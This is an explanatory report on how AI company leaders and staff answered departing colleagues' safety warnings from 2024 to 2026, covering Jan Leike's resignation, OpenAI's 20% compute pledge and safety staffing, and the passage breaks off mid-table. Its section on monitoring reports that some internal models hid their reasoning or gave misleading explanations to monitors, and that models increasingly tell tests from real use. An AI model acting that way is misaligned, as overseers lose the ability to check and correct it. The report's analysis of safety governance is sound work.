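# How AI company staff who stayed answered colleagues' warnings about safety preparation, 2024 to 2026

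## What is being defended, and the forms a defence can take

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are both trying to build AI far more capable than any that exists. Since 2024, some of their employees have resigned or lost their jobs and then said publicly that their former employer is not preparing adequately for what it is building. Some of the leaders and colleagues who stayed dispute what the critics say happened, while others accept the account but dispute the conclusion. By 2026, some people who still worked at the companies agreed with much of the criticism.

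### AGI, superintelligence, alignment and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI models, reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. It also describes a scale proposed by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, on which ChatGPT already counted as "Emerging" AGI, the lowest of five levels. Whether a company is ready for AGI could therefore depend heavily on the definition used.

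Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it "is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported his remark alongside new demands in Congress for a ban.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. A capable system can still be misaligned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, gives the example of a system whose confident answers pass human checks even though it has the information to recognise that they are wrong.

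Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. Safety researchers need it for their experiments and compete for it with the teams that train the next product, so arguments about compute are usually about priorities.

### Why the preparation would have to come first

Shah and colleagues argue that a company has to design safeguards against incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity before one happens, because even one would be unacceptable. With most other risks, it can wait for small harms and fix whatever caused them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which predates the current companies' products, bases the argument on two premises: that AGI has more than a small probability of arriving, and that the outcome could be catastrophic if it arrives before anyone knows how to control it.

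Timing makes the problem worse. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will have very powerful systems by 2030, and also that AI will by then do much of the research itself, which would leave people little calendar time to notice a problem and react. They therefore favour safeguards that a developer could quickly add to its existing training methods. OpenAI's charter includes a related concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions.

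Anyone can do only so much in advance. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of the company's principles, rejects the assumption that theory alone can predict every alignment problem, and argues for learning from systems in real use. Under this policy, which the company calls iterative deployment, it releases systems in steps, observes what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. The document also says that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the version of this problem that governments face an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

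In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, says the median view in one survey of AI researchers was something like a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. Some researchers reject the premise that AI poses such a danger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read. OpenAI cannot easily use LeCun's argument in its own defence, because its statement of principles lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible outcomes.

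### Five parts of preparation

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he listed the work he thought deserved much more of the company's effort. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reproduced the list, which included security, monitoring, preparedness and alignment. Whether a company is "prepared" is easier to judge if the question is split into staff, compute, testing before release, security and monitoring, and a plan for superintelligence, because a company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

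Outsiders can count staff, up to a point. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. It also looked at a December 2023 announcement of research grants from Superalignment, OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence. Of the announcement's ten contributors, excluding administrative and communications staff, three still worked at the company. These counts don't show how many people do the work now, and that number is hard to establish from outside because OpenAI said at the time that it was integrating the team across its research efforts.

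People inside a company can easily measure how much compute a team receives, but outsiders have almost no way to do so. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a share of its compute, and Leike said the team sometimes struggled to get what it needed. Settling that kind of disagreement requires allocation records, which companies do not normally publish.

The method for testing models before release is more public. Shah and colleagues describe a version in which researchers first work out how someone could cause severe harm with a capable model. They then write tasks that stand in for the dangerous capability and set the score at which safeguards become necessary. If a model reaches that score, a separate "red team" attacks the safeguards. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real attacker may try much harder than a company's own testers.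 OpenAI's rules for this are in its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A reader can ask how long the tests ran, who ran them and what result would have stopped the release. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected and a clean result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

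Security keeps people from stealing a model, for instance by limiting how many employees can reach its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without a second person's approval. Monitoring watches what users and the model itself are doing. Shah and colleagues suggest treating the AI as an untrusted insider, much as a bank treats an employee with access to the vault. Monitoring depends on monitorability, which is how far people can detect what a model is doing or intending, for example by reading its written reasoning. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that human control was falling behind AI's power. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given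 misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and nobody outside has checked the tests. If the account is right, a company with a large monitoring team could still be getting worse at detecting what its models are doing.

Developers have published least about plans for superintelligence. A system gets harder to supervise the further its abilities exceed its supervisor's, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind hope to use AI to help. OpenAI describes its belief that this will work for superintelligence as "not yet proven". Shah and colleagues leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. These are research directions, and a critic who says that no company has a finished plan is probably right.

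### Five forms of reply

Suppose a tester leaves an AI company and writes that its latest model got four days of safety testing before release, and that this was too little. Her former colleagues could answer her in at least five ways.

- They can deny the charge: "It got three weeks, and the dates are in the log." Either the log bears this out or it does not.
- They can point to resources: "We have doubled the testing team since January." This may well be true, and it is compatible with everything she wrote. A doubled team may still be too small, or may still get four days.
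- They can say that she misread the work or saw only part of it: "Four days was the final round. Another group had been testing earlier versions since the winter." Large companies do keep teams apart, so the reply is often plausible, but a reader has to take it on trust unless the company opens its records to an outsider.
- They can say that readiness cannot yet be judged: "Nobody knows how much testing the next model will need until we have built it." The difficulty with this one is that it also rules out any claim to be ready.
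- They can concede the charge and defend the decision to continue: "She is right, four days was too short. If we stop, a competitor that tests for two will be first." The argument has now moved away from preparation and on to competition, where the questions are whether the competitor exists and whether being first would make anything safer.

Real replies mix these defences. After Leike's resignation, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that the company had to "keep elevating" its safety work, which is an appeal to effort and resources. Quartz's *OpenAI's leaders say they'll 'keep elevating' safety* reported that they also wrote in the same post that they could not imagine every future scenario, which is a step towards saying that nobody can fully judge readiness in advance.

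### Disputes over facts and disputes over standards

In another invented example, Ruth has left an AI company where Daniel still works. They agree on the facts. Sixty of the company's 1,500 employees work on safety. Testers spent three weeks on the newest model and found no capability that would help someone build a weapon, though the model sometimes detected that it was being tested. Nobody has a method for supervising a system much more capable than its supervisors. Ruth concludes that the company is unprepared, while Daniel concludes that it is doing what it should.

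Ruth thinks a developer should be able to show that a system is acceptably safe before releasing it. Engineers call such an argument, with its supporting evidence, a safety case, and three weeks of tests that the model may have recognised as tests do not amount to one. Daniel asks whether anyone has found a specific danger that the present safeguards cannot handle. Nobody has, so he would release the model, monitor it and fix problems as they appear. They disagree about what must be shown before release, so Daniel could read another forty pages of Ruth's records without changing his mind. The log could settle only a factual dispute, such as whether the tests took three weeks or four days.

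Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected in March 2025 to the company's *How we think about safety and alignment*. According to Fortune (2025), he complained that OpenAI was rewriting its own history and that the document favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The first complaint is about facts, and the second is about who bears the burden of proof. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* starts from the uncertainty that OpenAI acknowledges but draws the opposite lesson, arguing that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence causes human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that.

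Disagreements over standards often rest on different forecasts of AI progress. OpenAI remarks that people who expected AI to advance by a sudden leap saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn. If progress is steady, developers can learn about future systems from the failures of current ones, and Daniel's approach looks reasonable. If it is not, those lessons may not carry over when they are needed. Shah and colleagues base their strategy on the assumption that progress will be roughly continuous. Whether they are right is a factual question, but no one can settle it in advance from a company's records.

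The same split appears among people with no employer to defend. The more than 100 experts who contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues largely agreed that current methods of managing risk are improving but insufficient. But they disagreed about how adequate today's safeguards will prove.

### Who is answering

A spokesperson's statement carries the company's approval, so a reader can hold the company to it later, though it may commit the company to very little. In response to the November 2026 report, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us." Employees had also told Axios they feared their leaders would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK found no response from executives to that allegation in the report.

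A leader who signs a statement has the power to decide the matter. When Altman and Brockman wrote in 2024 that it was acceptable for safety work to delay releases, they controlled the release dates, and readers could later compare what they wrote with what the company did. They also had more to lose than anyone else if the public believed Leike.

An employee's personal post commits only its author. It is valuable because its author has first-hand knowledge, usually of one team, and may be taking a risk by posting. Employees who praise their employer are paid by it and often own shares in it. Agreeing with a critic is riskier, so it deserves more weight. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed a departing colleague's warning. Their endorsements mattered because of that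 risk, though they did not represent Anthropic's position.

Some statements fall in between. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI's newsroom account posted "a note from our research leaders" about three dismissed safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced the text, which carries no individual's name, so readers cannot tell which of the leaders stand behind it. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing includes "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Such a filing carries more weight than a social media post because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors in it. But lawyers also list risk factors to protect the company from later lawsuits, so the phrase is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's leaders think such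 a catastrophe is.

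## May 2024: OpenAI's leaders answer Jan Leike

Jan Leike ran OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. Both announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that they were leaving. By Saturday, Leike had published his criticisms, and OpenAI's chief executive and president had replied.

### From Tuesday to Saturday

When Sutskever left, he called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he had no doubt that its AGI would be "both safe and beneficial." Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, took this as a sign that he was not leaving over safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, which summarised a Bloomberg report, instead attributed his departure to a disagreement with Altman about the pace of AI development.

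Ilya Sutskever had led the same team as Leike, so his confidence in OpenAI would be a strong point in its favour if he had given reasons for it, but he gave none. He also had a motive to leave quietly. Six months earlier, as a board member, he had helped remove Altman as chief executive, and he had apologised within days. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time also discouraged criticism. Altman and Brockman did not cite his remark when they answered Leike.

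On the day of the announcement, OpenAI published Altman's message to staff about Sutskever. Altman called the parting "very sad" and said that the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had led the development of GPT-4, would bring "rapid and safe progress". Leike's own announcement that day said only "I resigned."

Leike explained his resignation in a thread on X on Friday 17 May. Altman replied almost immediately that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and that the company was committed to doing it. Altman promised a longer post within a couple of days, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Brockman published it on Saturday morning, signed "Sam and Greg".

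### Leike's five charges

Leike began by saying that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He did not describe the arguments or say who had taken which side.

Leike next complained that "much more of our bandwidth" should go into getting ready for the next generations of models. His list of areas included security, monitoring, preparedness, alignment, confidentiality, societal impact and adversarial robustness, which is how well a model's safeguards hold when someone is trying to break them. Much of this lay outside the Superalignment team's remit, so he was asking for more than a bigger budget for his own group.

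Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

Leike's best-known line was that, over the past years, safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He named no product, though OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o, a model with a lifelike speaking voice, that week.

He also worried that OpenAI would not solve these problems in time. He said they were hard to get right and that he was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there".

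Leike wanted OpenAI to become a "safety-first AGI company"; he did not ask it to stop building AGI. He ended by telling its employees that he was counting on them to change the culture. Lawfare explained that his departure carried weight because OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about AI risk to work, with the best systems to study, talented colleagues and immense resources. Leike said he had joined for much the same reason. On 28 May he announced that he was moving to Anthropic, which suggests that he objected more to how OpenAI was building advanced AI than to anyone building it.

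### What Altman and Brockman wrote

The joint statement, which Neowin reproduced in full, has fewer than 500 words. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said they wanted to explain their overall strategy because his departure had raised questions. This let them describe OpenAI's work without going through his complaints.

They first claimed credit for raising awareness of AGI. They wrote that OpenAI had shown what scaling up AI models could achieve, had called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular, and had helped pioneer the science of testing systems for catastrophic risks. Leike had not disputed any of this. His list included "preparedness", which overlaps with the testing work, but his complaint was that OpenAI was doing too little of it.

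They also said that OpenAI had been laying the foundations for safe deployment. They gave the example of GPT-4, saying the company's teams had done "a great deal of work" to release it safely and had since improved its behaviour and their monitoring of abuse as they learned from its use.

The third claim came closest to what Leike had asked for. "The future is going to be harder than the past," OpenAI's leaders wrote, and safety work would have to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They cited the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted in 2023, as a way of making that work systematic. The promise to "keep elevating" safety work implies that it had already been rising, while Leike had described it falling behind. Both could be true if safety work had grown but product work had grown faster.

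The passage on release dates concerned future systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Altman and Brockman said that making such systems safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", including work on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too difficult for them to check unaided. They did not know when OpenAI would reach its "safety bar for releases", and said it was "ok if that pushes out release timelines".

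Axios read this as an answer to the charge that OpenAI was rushing products to market, and it is the most concrete commitment in the statement. But Altman and Brockman did not define the bar or say who would decide whether a model had met it. They also promised nothing about training. Ten days later, on 28 May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, the kind of model Leike had been asking it to prepare for, and that it expected "the next level of capabilities" from it.

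Altman and Brockman also wrote that they could not imagine every future scenario, and so needed "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "world-class security". Neowin's writer found the announcement vague, and took it to mean that the best way to test for safety is to develop a real product rather than anticipate a hypothetical super AI. That reading is a little too strong. Altman and Brockman also promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales", which could include work on systems that do not exist yet, though they did not say how much.

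Near the end they wrote that there is "no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI". Leike, who had just called the problems hard, could have agreed. But the statement doesn't help decide how much effort OpenAI should put into those problems, and a company without a playbook could reasonably decide to put much more effort into developing one.

| Leike's charge | Reply from Altman and Brockman | Verdict |
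|---|---|---|
| He and OpenAI's leaders disagreed about its core priorities | They described a strategy of delivering AI's benefits while reducing its risks, and did not mention the disagreement | Partly answered |
| Much more effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models | Altman agreed that there was "a lot more to do"; both said that safety work must keep rising, but gave no figure or date | Conceded |
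| His team was sometimes short of compute | None | Not addressed |
| Safety culture had come second to products | They cited the work on GPT-4 and said that safety could delay releases | Partly answered |
| OpenAI was not on course to solve the problems in time | They said that the work would get harder and that safe systems would be possible, without explaining why they expected to succeed | Partly answered |

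OpenAI's leaders did not fully answer any of the five charges. The concession also does not cover Leike's point that safety should get a larger share of the company's effort, because OpenAI could do "a lot more" safety work without increasing that share.

The most serious gap is the silence on compute. OpenAI had publicly pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to aligning superintelligence, so Leike's complaint raised the question of whether the company had kept its word. Altman may have had innocent reasons for not replying, since companies treat compute budgets as commercial secrets and he may not have wanted a public quarrel with a man he had just thanked. But he could have said that the team had received what OpenAI promised without revealing any numbers. His silence doesn't prove that Leike was right, but it 

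means the people best placed to correct Leike's account didn't challenge it.

### Whether GPT-4 says anything about later models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it announced the Superalignment team. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, the company wrote in the announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that managing the risk would require, among other things, "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". By OpenAI's own account, the problem was still unsolved after its work on GPT-4.

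The two kinds of work are also technically different. To make a model like GPT-4 behave well, developers rely heavily on people who compare its answers, and then train it to produce the kind people prefer. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. Leike worried about systems "much smarter than us", whose answers people may be unable to judge.

His team's plan for those systems was to get AI to do alignment research. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview recorded in the team's first weeks, he divided research into two parts. He expected ordinary progress in the field to make AI very good at designing and running experiments. His team would have to automate the other part, which was deciding which research directions to pursue, which ideas might work and what to do after each result. Monitoring ChatGPT for abuse is useful, but it does little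 to advance that plan.

GPT-4's release is better evidence about OpenAI's culture. If OpenAI's teams did put a great deal of work into releasing the model safely, OpenAI did not always put safety second. But Leike complained partly that things had got worse, and he dated his team's troubles to the previous few months. A release from March 2023 can't show how OpenAI treated safety work in the spring of 2024.

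The example still has some merit if progress is steady, because OpenAI's experience in finding and fixing faults would then carry over to later models. Leike's own record partly supports the idea that safety research and product work help each other. In his thread he credited his team with InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, and OpenAI later used the same method to make ChatGPT. But that research came before the product that needed it, and Leike was asking for more research of that kind.

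Altman and Brockman could have cited a stronger example from Leike's thread, his team's work on weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers use a weaker model to train a stronger one to learn whether a less capable supervisor can guide a more capable system, so the work bears directly on future models. Citing it that weekend would have been awkward, because OpenAI had just confirmed that the team no longer existed as a separate unit.

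### What colleagues posted

Several OpenAI employees wrote publicly that they were disappointed to see Leike and Sutskever go. Carroll Wainwright, a researcher who had worked with Leike for two and a half years, wrote that "no one pushed harder than he did to make AGI safe and beneficial" and that the company would be "poorer without him." Hetzner quoted the post on 15 May, two days before Leike published his criticisms, so Wainwright cannot have been endorsing them.

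An employee who posts as roon responded to the thread by quoting Leike's closing appeal to OpenAI's staff to "feel the AGI" (to take seriously what they were building) and to act with the gravity it called for. Roon agreed with the appeal but wrote that he did not endorse the rest of the thread. He did not say which of Leike's claims he thought were wrong.

Neither post helps settle whether the team was short of compute or whether product work had taken priority over safety. Wainwright and roon both respected Leike's seriousness about AGI, and one of them thought he had overstated his case or was wrong.

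### The end of the team and Schulman's appointment

Bloomberg first reported on 17 May that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" the Superalignment team. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company achieve its safety goals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024).

It is unclear whether the reorganisation or the resignations came first. Bloomberg reported that the team ended after its two leaders left, while OpenAI told Axios that the change had begun "weeks ago". If OpenAI was right, Leike may have resigned from a job that was already disappearing, and the reorganisation could have been one of his disagreements with the leadership. If the decision came after he left, the company may have chosen not to seek successors because the two leaders were hard to replace. Leike did not mention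 the change in his thread.

Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams. Axios reported that the companies said safety work should happen throughout an organisation rather than in a silo, while critics said a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Leike's experience is a problem for the critics' argument, because he had a dedicated team, an executive's title and a public pledge of compute, and by his account the team still ran short. But outsiders could at least ask whether a named team had received what OpenAI promised it, which became much harder once the researchers had moved into other groups.

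On 28 May, an OpenAI spokesperson told CIO Dive that John Schulman, a co-founder who specialised in large language models, had taken on "an expanded role as head of alignment science". The company would coordinate alignment work within research instead of running it as a separate effort, which it believed would be "more effective for long-term safety research". It also expected its investment to increase over time. The spokesperson was directly answering critics of the reorganisation, but gave no figure for the investment and no evidence that the new structure worked better.

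The Decoder described a less flattering explanation for the team's end, that OpenAI's managers had come to think AGI was further away than the safety researchers believed and had cut the team's resources accordingly. Yann LeCun similarly argued that people who share a "distorted view of reality" grow more extreme together until their employer sidelines them. But The Decoder pointed out that this theory is hard to reconcile with the choice of Schulman to take over alignment research, because he had recently said on a podcast that AGI might be possible within two or three years. If he believed that, he had very little time to do the research, apparently on top of his existing work.

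The same day, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and recommend changes. Altman was one of the four directors leading it, so he would help assess the company he ran. Its other members included Schulman, Pachocki and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. OpenAI later made it an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

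Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* that Schulman had left the company by 6 August, less than three months after Leike. Later that month, Fortune (2024) listed him among departures that also included the researchers Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. His exit does not show that the new arrangement had failed, but it meant OpenAI had to find its third head of alignment work that year.

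## 2023 to 2024: whether safety work got the compute and staff it was promised

In May 2024 Altman and Brockman did not answer Leike's complaint that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Judging that complaint requires knowing how much compute OpenAI promised and how much the team received. OpenAI published its promise in July 2023 but does not appear to have published how much the team received, and even people close to the team were unsure how to interpret the promise.

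### The pledge of July 2023

In OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever promised that, over four years, the company would put 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" into the problem of aligning superintelligence. They hoped to solve its core technical challenges within the same four years, which end in July 2027.

The words "secured to date" limit the promise to computing power that OpenAI had, or had arranged to get, by 5 July 2023. Leike and Sutskever did not say how much that was or define "secured", which could cover chips already running, chips on order or time booked in a partner's data centres.

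It is less clear who was to receive the compute. Leike and Sutskever did not promise all of it to their own team, though a reader could easily assume they did, because the opening paragraph mentions the new team and the 20% in a single sentence. Further down, they called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and added that they expected many other teams to contribute.

But Leike and Sutskever tied the compute to one problem, aligning superintelligence. OpenAI already had people working on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, disinformation and bias, and the two described the new team's work as an addition to this. They treated superintelligence separately partly because they did not expect existing alignment methods to work on it.

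Journalists read the pledge differently from the start. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described it as a fifth of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post referred to compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could suggest that later purchases counted too. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

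### What people close to the team told Fortune

Four days after Leike published his criticisms, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised compute. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, relied on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI gave each group a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond that budget. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests, although the team's total compute never came close to 20%. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Neither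 replied to Kahn.

The team still published its weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023. One source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five backed Leike and said that access to compute got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, never came back to work. Another source said the shortage had affected the team from the beginning. If so, OpenAI was giving the team too little compute even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was leading it, and the boardroom fight can't fully explain the shortage.

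All of Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. He published no documents and no figure for what the team received. His account is still fairly strong evidence that the team got much less than 20%, since half a dozen people agreed on this and described a specific budgeting process that OpenAI could have contradicted. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders singled the team out, because chips were scarce and Kahn did not report how often the company refused requests from other groups.

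### The same promise at 0.5%, 2% and 20%

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. The method matters when capacity grows quickly, as at a hypothetical company that has 100 units of compute in the year it makes the pledge and triples its capacity every year.

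| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's capacity | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 | 100% |
| 20 units once, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The most generous reading of the promise gives 800 units of compute, forty times as much as the least generous, which gives 20. A reading of 80 units is also possible because people use "compute" to mean both machines and the work machines do. If the company has secured a fixed number of hours on its chips, it can use a fifth of them only once, but if it has secured the chips themselves, it can reserve a fifth of them and run them every year. The 800-unit reading is possible only if "secured to date" is ignored.

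Suppose the company gives its alignment team 2 units in the first year. A researcher on the team says, "You promised us 20% and we got 2%." The finance chief replies that the company promised 20 units by the end of the fourth year and has 18 left to provide. Both have calculated correctly. The finance chief could leave all 18 until the last year, when they would take up less than 1% of the company's capacity.

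If other teams used 18 units in the same year to filter the chatbot's answers and test for misuse, the chief executive could truthfully announce that 20% of that year's compute went to safety. The researcher's complaint would still be true, and whether the company had kept its pledge would depend on whether it covered safety in general or only the alignment of superintelligence.

The team was asking for more compute, which weakens one defense OpenAI could have given for leaving most of it until late. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work, so the team might reasonably have needed little at first. But compute that arrived in the fourth year would have been of limited help to a team trying to solve the problem within four years, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

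Kahn's article appeared less than eleven months into the four years. A small total by then could not by itself have broken a promise to provide 20 units at any time before the deadline. It would have broken a promise of 20% every year and may have broken one of 5% every year, but Kahn's sources gave no figure that would settle this.

A 2026 New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, reported that the team received only around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. If OpenAI's capacity was growing fast and the percentage refers to current capacity, that might not have been far below an even share of the smallest amount the pledge could mean. In the invented company, 5 units make up 5% of capacity in the first year but only 1.7% in the second. The old hardware counts against OpenAI, because an hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one, so a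 count of hours would overstate how much computing the team received.

OpenAI's announcement best fits the 20-unit or 80-unit version. Anyone who expected a fifth of all the compute the company would ever buy was expecting more than it had promised. But Kahn's sources measured the team's compute against what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is the right comparison, and still found that the team got far less than promised.

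### How OpenAI described the pledge a year later

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. They cited the original announcement and Kahn's article, but their wording was broader than the original commitment. They left out "secured to date" and referred to AI safety in general instead of the alignment of superintelligence.

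Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years and was still upholding the commitment. He added that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not only to one team. In his answer on compute, he did not state how much any team had received. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) paraphrased the promise as 20% of the company's computing resources, omitting the limit to resources OpenAI had already secured.

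Altman repeated the message on X the next day. He wrote that, "as we said last july", OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company (post reproduced in Dataconomy, 2024). He also mentioned an agreement under discussion that would give the US AI Safety Institute early access to OpenAI's next model. Engadget put the early access in its headline, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

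| Wording | 20% of what | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured by then | Four years | Aligning superintelligence |
| U.S. Senate, 22 July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | None given | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, 31 July 2024 | At least 20% of the resources OpenAI had secured | Several years | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | None given | Safety efforts across the company |

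Kwon was right that OpenAI had not reserved the compute for a single team, since Leike and Sutskever had written that many teams would contribute. But they meant contributions to aligning superintelligence, and they had described the safety of ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Kwon said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, which made it possible to count toward it work that the announcement had treated as separate. He may have known of a broader intention inside OpenAI, but the company hadn't published it.

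If "the computing resources" in Altman's version means all of OpenAI's compute at any given time, he was promising far more than Leike and Sutskever had promised. Even spread over every kind of safety work, a fifth of current compute could easily leave more for aligning superintelligence than the original pledge did. But it could also leave nothing, because a company could reach 20% just by moderating a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

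The broader count is defensible. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, pointed out that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models came from researchers mainly worried about AGI. If the two kinds of research overlap that much, a strict division between them is artificial. OpenAI could have made this argument openly by saying that it had changed its mind about where the compute should go. Altman and Kwon instead presented the broader commitment as the one the company had made all along.

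### How many people worked on AGI safety

The argument about staff began with an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He told Goldman that about 30 people had been focused on AGI safety, meaning the long-term risks of very powerful AI, and that only about 16 were left by August. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up".

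An estimate of around 30 for the whole company is plausible, because Kahn put the Superalignment team at about 25 people when OpenAI broke it up. Goldman also named departing researchers who had drawn less attention than Leike, including Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. But Kokotajlo was counting colleagues at a company he had left four months earlier, and he did not publish a list. He acknowledged that he could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving.

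Kokotajlo also told Goldman that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could continue similar work. Goldman did not report whether Kokotajlo included all of them in the 16 people he said remained. If he left some out, he overstated the loss of expertise, though he could still have been right about the loss of people whose main job was AGI safety.

OpenAI did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers. It had not replied by the time Fortune published the interview, but in a statement added the next day, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of building "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI did not give its own count of AGI safety staff or define who would be included, so Kokotajlo's rough figure is the best one available.

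Even an exact count could have been different under another definition. In the table below, the AGI safety figures are Kokotajlo's and the other figures are invented.

| Group | Before | After |
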